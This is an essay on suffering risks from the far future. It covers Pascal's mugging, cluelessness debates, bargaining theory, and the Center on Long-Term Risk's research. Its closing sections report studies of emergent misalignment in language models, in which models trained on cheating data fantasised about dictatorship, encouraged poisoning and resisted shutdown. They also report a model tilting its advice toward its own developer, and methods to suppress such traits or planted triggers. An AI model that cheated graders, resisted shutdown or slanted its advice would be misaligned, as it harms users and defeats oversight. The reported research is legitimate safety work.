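Pascal's first reaction to the mugger was sound, since a promise of 20,000 livres is less believable than a promise of 100. Perhaps the probability we assign to a claim about enormous numbers of people should fall at least as fast as the number of people grows.

Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with an early version of this idea, which he posted in reply to Yudkowsky. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others. If 10¹⁵ lives depend on one person's choice, at most about one in 10¹⁵ people can be that person. Anyone who thinks she is that person should start from a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, which cancels out the size of the stake. Raising the stake to 10²⁰ lives lowers the probability to about 10⁻²⁰, so the expected number of lives affected stays the same.

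A penalty this strong can make people ignore good evidence. If there might one day be 10²⁰ people, an astronomer who saw an asteroid heading for Earth would have to conclude that her telescope was broken. Yudkowsky raised a similar problem for a rule that penalises hypotheses that require a lot of computation. Such a rule might lead us to think that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which would take much less computation than real galaxies.

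A milder version is easier to accept. An s-risk with 10²⁰ victims requires everything that one with 10¹⁵ requires, and the suffering must also spread to 100,000 star systems. If the sceptic gives that spread a probability of one in 1,000, the expected gain from the action falls from a billion lives to a million. This discount is ordinary caution about a longer chain of assumptions, but the action is still 100 times better than the certain programme. To cancel the higher stake completely, the sceptic would need to lower the probability by a factor of 100,000. It would be suspicious if the evidence justified exactly that factor.

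### Thorstad's criticisms of the arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks published calculations about existential risk are often wrong even before these puzzles arise. His 2023 working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines calculations such as one by Bostrom, who estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth over the next billion years. On that estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives.

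Thorstad objected that this calculation concerns the risk over the whole billion years, which nobody can reduce just by making the present century safer. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of surviving all ten million centuries, the average risk could be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century. He also complained that such calculations ignore background risk, meaning the other disasters that might kill the people we have saved. And he thought they assume the population will be as large as resources allow, although people may prefer small families.

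Another of his papers, *High Risk, Low Reward*, examines what a safe century is worth if the danger returns afterwards. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century alone raises the average to five. The gain would be one century at any constant level of risk. At 1% per century, for example, the average would rise from 99 centuries to 100. A safe century is worth much more than this only if the danger falls sharply soon afterwards.

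His point about duration applies even more strongly to s-risks because suffering, unlike extinction, lasts only as long as something keeps causing it. Suppose the 10¹⁵ lives came from a billion new victims per century for a million centuries. If there is a 1% chance in each century that war, breakdown or a change of heart ends the suffering, it will last 100 centuries on average, with 10¹¹ victims. The action is then worth 500 lives by the proponent's estimate and one by the sceptic's, so both should prefer the programme that spares 10,000.

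A proponent can reply that some s-risks might be impossible to end, for example if machines enforced them. A 1% chance of this would raise the expected number of victims to about 10¹³. The proponent's action would then be worth 50,000 lives and beat the programme again, while the sceptic's would be worth only 100. Nearly all the value would then come from the unendable case, so the proponent needs evidence about how permanent such a system could be.

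Background risk also makes an s-risk less likely to begin, because humanity may die out before it can settle other planets. And preventing an s-risk this century is worth less if something else could cause similar suffering in the next. Thorstad's point about population applies less well to s-risks that come from threats. Parents may not want large families, but someone who threatens to torture digital minds has a reason to make as many as possible, and copying them may be easy. His point applies better to incidental s-risks, which depend on somebody having a use for all those minds.

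### Whether the probabilities are really tiny

Many proponents reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging because they don't think the probabilities involved are tiny. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on Pascal's mugging says people sometimes misuse the term for any high-stakes case, whatever the probability, and compares work on existential risk to voting. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) found it hard to construct a rule that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But he thought it naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion.

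Andrew Gelman and colleagues estimated that an average American voter had about one chance in 60 million of deciding the 2008 presidential election. The proponent's five in a billion is roughly a third of that, so anyone who votes to affect the result should not dismiss the proponent's figure as absurdly small. The sceptic's one in 100 billion is about 1,700 times smaller than the voter's chance. The voter's figure comes from polls and past elections, while both s-risk figures are guesses.

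People who worry about extinction have another reply that s-risk researchers can't easily use. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, considered the case for mathematicians to work on AI safety. If they could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million people in expectation. This figure counts only people alive now, so it doesn't depend on a huge future population. The victims of most s-risks don't exist yet, and these risks matter so much largely because there might be so many victims.

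In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) built two models in which the effects of present actions become harder to predict the further ahead one looks. He concluded that the case for longtermism may depend either on plausible but non-obvious factual claims or on a tolerance for fanaticism.

For s-risks, one of those factual claims is how much difference researchers can make. The example assumed that an action removes one millionth of the risk, which may be too low. Suppose instead that the field's 50 or so researchers together remove 1% of the risk over their careers, or 0.02% each, and that their work does not accidentally increase it. The chance that one career prevents an s-risk would then be one in a million by the proponent's estimate and two in a billion by the sceptic's. Both exceed the threshold of one in a billion, even if one counts only the chance of making a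 difference.

A career could also match the programme that spares 10,000 people for certain even if the s-risk had far fewer victims. The s-risk would need to have ten billion victims using the proponent's estimate, or five trillion using the sceptic's. For the original action, which removed only a millionth of the risk, those figures were two trillion and 10¹⁵. So the reply that the probabilities aren't tiny is much more convincing if research can remove 1% of the risk, but nobody has yet shown that it can.

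## Whether anyone can tell which actions would reduce the risk

The estimate of what a researcher's career might achieve rests on the assumption that the work would not accidentally make an s-risk more likely, and nobody can be sure of that. Similarly, a man who hears a burglar downstairs is in real danger but may not know whether switching on the light would scare the burglar off or provoke him.

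Suppose an action lowers the probability of an s-risk by a fixed amount with probability q, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. On average it then achieves this fraction of the full reduction:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

At q = 0.51 the fraction is 0.02, so the action helps slightly. One career would then lower the chance of an s-risk by one in 50 million instead of one in a million on the proponent's estimate, and by four in 100 billion instead of two in a billion on the sceptic's. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, the average becomes q − 2(1 − q) = 3q − 2, and the action helps only if q is above two-thirds.

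These sums need a value for q. If all anyone can say is that q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the average effect lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so it could be positive or negative. Even a real and enormous danger would then be no reason to take the action or to avoid it.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean being unable to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a harmless kind from a troubling one.

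Her example of the harmless kind is a woman who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are conceived. One of those children might become a murderous dictator. Such effects don't fade with time or reliably cancel out. Ten thousand equal effects, each as likely to be good as bad, typically leave a surplus of around a hundred on one side. But as far as anyone can tell, walking past the old lady is just as likely to produce a dictator, so the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the expected value of either choice.

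Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects, different reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Foreign aid might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. None of these arguments has an equal and opposite one that cancels it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to her paper, contends that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she thought.

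S-risk research is like distributing bednets in that its supporters expect specific good effects from their work, but there are also specific reasons to fear bad ones.

### A range in place of a number

The simplest response to complex cluelessness is to settle on a single estimate anyway and choose whatever looks best in expectation. Greaves called this the sceptical response and allowed that it might be correct. But according to Lewis (2023), *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested calling it naive, because our uncertainty about a charity's total effects is too deep to summarise in one number.

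Greaves and Mogensen both explored imprecise probabilities, in which a person's belief is a range, or more exactly a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't choose between. A range requires a new rule for making decisions. Greaves compared three, which give different verdicts when q lies between 0.4 and 0.6:

- An option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set. Acting and doing nothing are then both acceptable.
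- An option is acceptable only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set. Then neither is acceptable.
- If the probabilities in the set disagree about whether an option is best, there is no fact about whether it is acceptable.

She thought the third came closest to explaining why such choices feel so uncomfortable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) used a permissive rule like the first, called the maximality rule. He concluded that no compelling decision theory gives serious weight to the long-term future, accounts for the depth of our uncertainty, and still supports effective altruists' usual priorities.

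Having a range around 0.5 is different from being sure that q is exactly 0.5. If we were sure, a small point in an action's favour would settle whether to take it. But if the action's effect could lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2, a guaranteed bonus of 0.01 only shifts the range to −0.19 to 0.21, and we still can't tell whether the action would do more good than harm.

### Measures that might backfire

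The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide describes several ways in which a sensible-looking measure could increase s-risks. One is that an attempt to give an AI human values could narrowly fail. Most goals an AI might have have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose values turned out completely wrong would probably not try to cause any. But an AI trained to care about suffering would take it into account in its decisions, and a small error could make it try to increase suffering instead of reducing it. Something similar happened on a tiny scale at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug caused it to learn to produce as much of that text as possible.

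If near misses are a serious danger, improving a very poor attempt at alignment until it almost works could make an s-risk more likely, even though complete success would make it less likely. One bug in a text generator is weak evidence for this, and engineers have strong reasons to check for such an obvious mistake.

Other measures have more ordinary problems. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) discusses campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, which might help a dangerous AI win human sympathy and then power. Another of his 2025 essays, *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, includes "attention hazards", or harms that come from drawing attention to something, among the drawbacks of building a movement. Publicity about worst cases could easily cause such harms.

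| Measure | How it could reduce s-risks | How it could increase them |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI human values | An AI is less likely to cause suffering as a side effect | A near miss, or a cruel owner whose AI now obeys him |
| Widening moral concern to more kinds of beings | Powerful people are less likely to ignore victims | People who value such beings might create many more, some with miserable lives |
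| Campaigning for digital minds | Fewer people mistreat them | A dangerous AI exploits the sympathy |
| Promoting suffering-focused ethics | More people try to prevent the worst futures | Some converts act rashly on bad calculations |
| Settling space | Settlers could relieve suffering on other planets | They would also have the resources to cause far more |
| Publicising worst cases | More people work on prevention | Someone copies the idea, perhaps to make a threat |

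The last row has a small precedent in the "AI torture chamber" that someone built from the published code of *The Pain Axis*. Apart from that, the middle and last columns are mostly conjecture, and nobody has measured the size of any of these effects. A story in which a measure backfires is as easy to invent as one in which it works, so a critic can't refute a proposal just by thinking of a way it might go wrong.

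### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center's guide, is a researcher there, though he states on his Effective Altruism Forum profile that his opinions are his own. In the guide he treated cluelessness as an objection that s-risk work might overcome, but in his four-part 2025 series he argued that nobody has overcome it, for s-risks or for any other attempt to do the most good for everyone.

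His main reason is what he calls unawareness. We have never thought of some of the outcomes that matter, and we have thought of others only in outline. "An AI takes over", for example, covers both a universe without feeling and one in which humans still live comfortably in a small part of it. An ordinary gambler is uncertain too, but she knows the possible results and what each would pay.

A single overlooked consideration can reverse the case for an action. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to speed up advanced AI development. He then came to think that such an AI might be catastrophic by default, and the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to preventing such a catastrophe. DiGiovanni thinks effective altruism has had enough such reversals that we should expect more.

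To compare two actions under these conditions, DiGiovanni proposed splitting each vague outcome into more specific versions, then calculating each action's expected value many times with different weights on those versions. One calculation might give the universe without feeling 80% of the weight and the comfortable corner 20%, and another might do the reverse. If one action comes out ahead every time, it is better, but if the results conflict, we can't compare the two. He argued that the results will nearly always conflict for actions aimed at the far future, because we have so little reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

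DiGiovanni argued that we can't assume the possibilities we have missed cancel out, because we don't come across possibilities at random. People who like to act may notice reasons for acting more readily, and people in a small movement tend to read the same things. Even if we don't know which way our sample is biased, we can't treat it as unbiased. When someone discovers a new drawback to campaigning for digital minds, she should probably become more pessimistic about whatever she hasn't yet discovered, but it is unclear by how much.

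In *Cluelessness*, a later summary, DiGiovanni (2026) reduced the argument to three premises. The first is that to prefer one action to another for the good of everyone affected, we need grounds to expect its total consequences to be better. The second is that we have no such grounds if our picture of those consequences is too vague. The third is that our picture is too vague for every pair of actions. He concluded that we would still have reason to be honest and compassionate and to look after the people we love, but not the kind of reason that draws people to effective altruism.

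This applies equally to preventing extinction and, if every distant effect counts, to distributing bednets, so it doesn't single out s-risks. It also gives no reason to think s-risks are unlikely. The debate continued in 2026, when the Effective Altruism Forum announced a competition for critiques of the argument and held an AMA, a question session with its author.

### Looking for robust measures

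One reply is to look for measures that would help in almost any future. DiGiovanni offered a version of it in the guide. If the world might soon enter a state that lasts practically for ever, such as a dictatorship equipped with advanced AI, we only need to foresee the next few decades well enough to avoid it, rather than the next million years.

By 2025 DiGiovanni still considered this one of the strongest approaches but no longer thought it sufficient. Someone has to know that the state really is worse than the likely alternatives, and also that a particular measure would steer away from it without disturbing anything else that matters as much. In one of his examples, a measure moves ten percentage points of probability from a future under an uncontrolled AI to one under benevolent people. It also moves one point from the uncontrolled AI to malevolent people. Suppose, with invented values,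 that the benevolent future is worth 100 and the uncontrolled AI 0. If the malevolent future is worth −500, the measure has a value of

0.1 × 100 − 0.01 × 500 = 5.

Suppose a measure has a 10% chance of working, which is worth 100, and a 1% chance of backfiring, which is worth −2,000. Its expected value is 10 − 20 = −10, so it does harm on average even though it is ten times as likely to work as to backfire. This is especially awkward for people who worry about s-risks, because they believe that some possible futures are that much worse than the rest.

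*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a 2026 response, recommends another way to seek robustness, which is to prefer simple arguments to long and fragile chains of reasoning. DiGiovanni agreed that each extra step makes an argument less likely to be right. But there may be very many complicated effects, so together they may not be small.

Past experience might also help show which approaches are robust. Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who knew nothing about computers or nuclear weapons. The altruist might still have done close to the best thing possible by promoting peace, wisdom and better institutions. DiGiovanni accepted this as evidence, but only weak evidence, because two centuries on Earth are a poor guide to the whole future of the universe. The example looks weaker still if farm animals count, because the stable, prosperous societies the altruist hoped for later built factory farms.

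### Learning first

If nobody knows which measures help, it seems natural to find out before acting, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose a measure will either reduce the risk or increase it by the same amount, and q, the probability that it reduces the risk, is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3. Acting now is worth nothing on average. If researchers could discover the true value of q first, they would act only if it was 0.7, and would then gain 0.4 of the full effect on average. The chance of that is one half, so the research is worth 0.2 of the full effect.

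The guide similarly recommends, on a longer timescale, leaving future people better informed about s-risks and better placed to prevent them. They will know more than we do, though they may have less time. DiGiovanni has since objected that even saving money or studying quietly has side effects. Other people might copy the saver and miss an urgent opportunity. A researcher who studies one kind of intervention may later attempt it because it is familiar, and do worse than if she had never thought about it. He admitted that these objections sound like nitpicking but thought the upsides were just as speculative.

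I find this the least convincing part of his case. Many side effects of quiet study seem like those of helping the old lady, where a story of benefit is as plausible as a story of harm. A researcher might neglect an urgent opportunity because of her reading, or notice one because of it. The objection is stronger when research influences companies or governments, because it then has specific effects with no obvious opposite to balance them. It also matters who uses the results. The sum above assumes that people who learn that q is 0.3 will refrain, which may be hard for an organisation that has raised money for a project.

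### Relying on nearer effects

Another reply is to set aside the effects we can't assess and act on those we can. Jesse Clifton, who led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, described a version of this. On this view, a donor should give money for bednets because it saves lives soon, and the donation's other effects are impossible to weigh up, so they provide no reason either way.

DiGiovanni had some sympathy for this but objected that the result depends on how we group the effects. A donor could equally say she is confident that the gift makes one particular wonderful future slightly less likely, and clueless about everything else. She would then have a reason not to give. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* answers that the natural way to divide the effects is person by person. We ask whether each person's prospects are better under one action or the other, and ignore the people for whom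 we can't tell.

If this approach succeeds, it justifies distributing bednets but not much s-risk research. We can't assess the prospects of most people who might suffer in an s-risk, so the research's intended benefit is among the effects we would ignore. DiGiovanni himself noted that anyone who takes this approach should arguably work on nearer problems. An s-risk project would be justified only if it also did some good soon, for example by making present AI systems less malicious towards their users.

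### Going with a best guess

Many people would rather reject one of DiGiovanni's premises than accept his conclusion. Suppose an engineer is about to release an AI that she has trained to torture digital minds. If no action is better than any other when we count everyone affected, we can't say that stopping her would have better consequences overall. Some philosophers consider a few such comparisons so obvious that they think any argument against them must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni answers that we can't simply see the balance of all future consequences the way we can see that an act is cruel. He could still want to stop the engineer because what she is doing is cruel.

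A more modest reply is that our judgment only has to be slightly better than chance. If it is right 51% of the time, q is 0.51, so 2q − 1 is positive and we should follow it. DiGiovanni, who attributes a view like this to Lewis, replied that nobody has tested our intuitions about the far future, and that the same biases that keep us from noticing possibilities may also distort those intuitions. We would need some reason to put q at 0.51 rather than 0.49.

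The same demand applies to his ranges, however. *A note against the maximality rule*, a 2026 competition entry, gives the example of someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk between 0.45 and 0.65. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the expected net effect lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the maximality rule doesn't favour the pause, though it would if the lower end of the probability range were 0.51. The decision therefore depends on exactly where the range ends, and evidence too weak to establish a single probability will seldom establish that either.

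Greaves had raised a related doubt in 2016. Decisions about whether to have children, which job to take or whether a country should go to war also involve good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. She suggested that paralysis may be just as misplaced in charity, or else that she had not yet identified what makes charity different. DiGiovanni thinks the difference is that we understand the mechanisms of everyday life fairly well and have often seen how similar choices turn out, but have no such experience of civilisations spread across space.

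That seems right as a difference of degree, and s-risk measures vary in degree too. A campaign to stop all space settlement would change nearly everything that happens afterwards, while a test that catches cruel behaviour in a model before its release would change much less. His argument makes me doubt that anyone should be confident about the campaign, but it gives me less reason to think that we know nothing about the test.

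### The Center's own checks

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, has taken part of the problem seriously. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes work on "strategic readiness", meaning when and how to intervene on s-risks robustly. Because many intuitive approaches can have unintended consequences, its staff have been developing tools for judging whether an intervention would reduce s-risks or could make things worse. They apply the tools to their own two main projects, one on malicious behaviour in AI models and the other on ways for AI systems to bargain without catastrophic conflict. In 2025 they also studied when promoting those bargaining methods might undermine the methods themselves.

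For 2026 the Center planned to identify the conditions under which it could safely put this work into practice, the ways it might backfire, and the outside events that would show the time was right. It hoped to hire one more researcher for this. A group that only wanted to justify its existing projects would have little reason to pay someone to look for their dangers. But much of the strategic readiness research remains unpublished, and the review does not mention any project the Center has dropped because of it.

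## What the research has produced so far

The first s-risk research group dates from 2013. Researchers in the field have had more than a decade to publish, so outsiders can judge them by their published work.

### The academic papers

Only a handful of peer-reviewed papers deal with s-risks by name or in substance. These are the main ones:

- Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability, and that a superintelligent AI could cause them or reduce them. It appeared in the journal Informatica.
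- Émile Torres (2018), in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks*, argued that settlers on distant planets would grow apart in body, culture and values. No government could keep the peace across such distances, so Torres expected terrible wars and recommended delaying colonisation. The journal was Futures.
- Steven Umbrello and Stefan Lorenz Sorgner (2019), in *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, argued in the journal Philosophies that an AI with a body might suffer in some sense even if it were not conscious.
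- Marko Kovic (2021), in *Risks of Space Colonization*, also in Futures, sorted the dangers of settling space and argued that some could outweigh all the good of humanity's survival. He called for international rules before settlement begins.
- Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposed a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks doing so. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness published it.

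Knutsson's 2025 ethical analysis of disasters involving suffering is a more recent addition.

All five papers present arguments rather than experiments, and a referee who accepts an argument for publication thinks it is worth considering, not necessarily that it is right. Umbrello and Sorgner use a sense of "suffering" that requires no conscious experience, whereas most people who worry about suffering would say that nothing bad is happening to a machine that feels nothing. Sotala and Gloor's claim about probability is hard to reconcile with the Center on Long-Term Risk's own guide, which in 2023 described the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction. Part of the difference may come from the definition, since the guide was discussing only the worst cases.

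Most of the literature has never gone through peer review. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, and only 16 carry the name of a journal, conference or workshop. The true number is a little higher, because the list omits the label from at least one paper that a major conference accepted. Of the 16, seven are about games and bargaining, three about language models, two about decision theory, two about animals and one about the long-term future of civilisation. The last is Sotala and Gloor's paper, the only one of the 16 whose summary on the list mentions suffering risks.

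The field's basic texts, such as Althaus and Gloor's essay, Baumann's typology and the Center's guide, all appeared on websites run by their authors or the authors' organisations. Publishing this way is quick, and forum readers often criticise a post within hours. But most of those readers belong to the same movement as the author, who can ignore their criticism more easily than a referee's.

### Changing how a conflict is fought

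The Center's main theoretical project began with the threats that could lead to agential s-risks. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist then at the Center, thought of a partial remedy in 2016. Baumann published the first account of it in 2017 and named it a "surrogate goal".

The idea is to make an AI care as much about preventing some harmless event as it does about preventing real harm. For example, an AI that protects people might also be built to object to the destruction of a certain box of worthless coins as strongly as it objects to someone being hurt. A blackmailer could then get the same leverage by threatening the coins. If the AI refused and he carried out his threat, nobody would be hurt.

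Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a more general and rigorous version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, looking for changes to a conflict that leave neither side worse off. In economics, a Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if establishing this doesn't require predicting how the conflict would otherwise have gone.

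Their main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that want the same oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Having an army is better whatever the other country does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. So both arm, and if both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts, and neither parliament can predict what the commissions will do.

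The parliaments can first make a binding agreement that bars both commissions from raising an army and requires each to treat a clash of demands as if it were the war. In this table, the first number in each pair is for Aliceland and the second for Bobbesia.

| What the commissions do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions must assume under the agreement | Real payoffs under the agreement |
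|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But when those choices would have led to war, the two leaders now arrive in the desert without soldiers. If the probability of war was *p*, each country gains 4*p* on average, and neither is worse off even if *p* was zero.

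Suppose, for example, that each commission would demand the desert with a probability of one quarter, which is what the standard theory predicts for this particular game if the two behave alike. With armies, each country can expect

(1/16)(−3) + (3/16)(2) + (3/16)(0) + (9/16)(1) = 0.75.

Under the agreement, the first term becomes (1/16)(1) and the total rises to 1. The parliaments can see that they should sign without doing this calculation.

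The two countries do need to trust each other's instructions. If Aliceland kept the agreement while Bobbesia secretly raised an army, Bobbesia could gain 5 and Aliceland would lose 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let each country see the other's instructions, and made each set apply only if the other country gave matching ones. Human governments can rarely arrange this, but computer programs that can read each other's code might be able to.

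### How far the theory reaches

The result assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. People often violate the second assumption. In a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman and colleagues, students played a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Roughly two-thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the Community Game, and only about a third when they called it the Wall Street Game. AI systems may be more consistent than students, which researchers could test.

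Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that, under their assumptions, finding out whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large game. They published the work in the journal Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems in 2022.

Another difficulty is that the parties may not want a safe Pareto improvement they are offered. If a clash no longer leads to war, Aliceland's parliament may be tempted to appoint a more aggressive commission. It may also fear that signing will make it look weak. And the two countries may disagree about which improvement to adopt. They could replace the war with an even split, or with an outcome worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia. Both countries prefer either outcome to the −3 they would get from war, but their disagreement over which to choose could prevent any deal.

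DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, all researchers at the Center, partly answered these worries in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). They imagined players who send programs to bargain for them. The programs can read one another and can renegotiate when they would otherwise clash wastefully. Under fairly mild conditions on what the players believe, each player prefers a program that can renegotiate. Each can then count on at least the lowest payoff it would get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the armed version of the desert dispute, if both countries are sure to arm, that minimum would be 0 instead of −3. They also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee anyone more than this minimum, so the players can still argue over the rest.

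Later papers relax other requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards, such as a promise to give up certain actions. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers an outsider who chooses which game other people will play without knowing how they will play it.

The most practical follow-up is *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), which lets the players pay each other, destroy some of their own wealth, or trade with outsiders. In one of its schemes, two drivers are heading towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. In the paper's units, a crash would leave them with 24 less between them than any other outcome. They agree to settle the matter with harmless tokens, and they sell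 an outsider the right to collect 24 units from them if the tokens come up "crash". If that happens, nobody crashes, but each driver ends up as badly off as after a real crash, so each has as much reason to avoid a token crash as a real one.

If the probability of a crash is 1 in 36, the outsider should be willing to pay 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, for this right. The outsider is making an ordinary bet and may lose, but the drivers keep the money whatever happens. Their combined expected payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows.

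To see how often safe Pareto improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments or the destruction of wealth made them substantially more common than under earlier methods, but payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. Random games aren't a sample of real conflicts, so the experiment compares the methods but can't show how many wars they would prevent.

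The Center has begun to look for practical uses of safe Pareto improvements. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how AI companies could make their systems more likely to use them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests that catch plainly bad behaviour in models. The Center has since made a first attempt to test whether language models will make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements, and has started to build a benchmark of how well models understand the idea. It describes progress as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". The project has so far produced sound mathematics, but there is no known case of anyone using it to settle a real conflict.

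### Experiments on the personas of language models

The Center's experimental work is about "personas", the characters that a language model can take on during training. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* links personas to s-risks because certain traits, such as spite, sadism and a strong urge to punish, would make deliberate cruelty more likely in a very powerful AI. The researchers first wanted to measure these traits and now mainly study how they arise and how to steer them.

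The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code made a model behave maliciously in general. At least two of the nine people credited on the *Nature* version, Niels Warncke and Daniel Tan, have worked at the Center. Its researchers then helped to show that milder training data can also cause the effect. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry to score well under a flawed grading system. GPT-4.1 then produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. In another study on the Center's list, researchers trained GPT-4.1 only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. It gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the original test questions on average, although nothing in its training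 data was obviously harmful.

Researchers at the Center also led the development of a remedy. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed the instruction when they tested the model. In their simplest experiment, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the added instruction was "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English.

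This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training doesn't have to change the model's general habits as much. The same technique reduced emergent misalignment when the researchers inserted an instruction asking for malicious behaviour. It also made it harder to plant hidden triggers in a model.

Other teams soon examined the technique. According to *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 conference paper, a strong version reduced emergent misalignment in three models from around 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%. However, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, from the same conference, found that the suppressed trait can return. This is more likely when a user's prompt puts the model in an internal state like the one the training instruction produced, even if the wording is different.

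In early 2026, the Center's own researchers published *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which raised a more basic doubt. A model that sees the same sentence throughout training may learn to show its new behaviour mainly when that sentence is present. A test without the sentence would then make the behaviour look weaker, whatever the sentence meant. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers repeated or extended seven earlier experiments. In some versions they replaced the inoculation instruction with an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about Venus. In others they used thousands of different wordings of the instruction so that the model couldn't tie the behaviour to a single wording.

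The results varied, but several went against the technique. When the researchers trained a model to answer in playful French, a fixed instruction to be playful suppressed the French as well as the playfulness. Irrelevant sentences also suppressed some traits. In the experiment on cheating, varying the wording removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. The researchers concluded that, in at least some cases, part of the apparent benefit came from the change between training and testing, but they couldn't say how much. They did only one training run for each data point, on fairly weak models, so these results also need repeating.

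The group published evidence against its own best-known method, which is a good sign about how it works. It then tried to improve the method. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that carries the bad trait. Researchers attach it while training the model on a mixture of good and bad behaviour, then discard it. In nine experiments on five families of models, adapters offered better trade-offs between keeping good traits and suppressing bad ones, though the size of the improvement was uncertain. *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, a summary by the same researchers, adds that adapters work against traits that a prompt can't easily bring out. No version was best at everything, and those that kept more of the good traits usually let through more of the bad ones.

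Another 2026 paper on the Center's list is less directly related to suffering. Jan Betley, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, including Warncke, found that a model's own values can quietly affect its advice. For example, when a user considering an investment in an AI company asked whether the AI bubble would burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic, Claude's developer, than if it was OpenAI.

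The Center on Long-Term Risk has described the experiment closest to s-risks only in outline. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions unpublished work on whether models become spiteful when trained on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A spiteful AI would accept a loss to make someone else worse off. The Center's list of outputs for 2026 doesn't include the results, but in the summer of 2026 the Center decided to concentrate on malevolent personas, and six of its eight summer fellows were working on personas.

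### What other people have taken up

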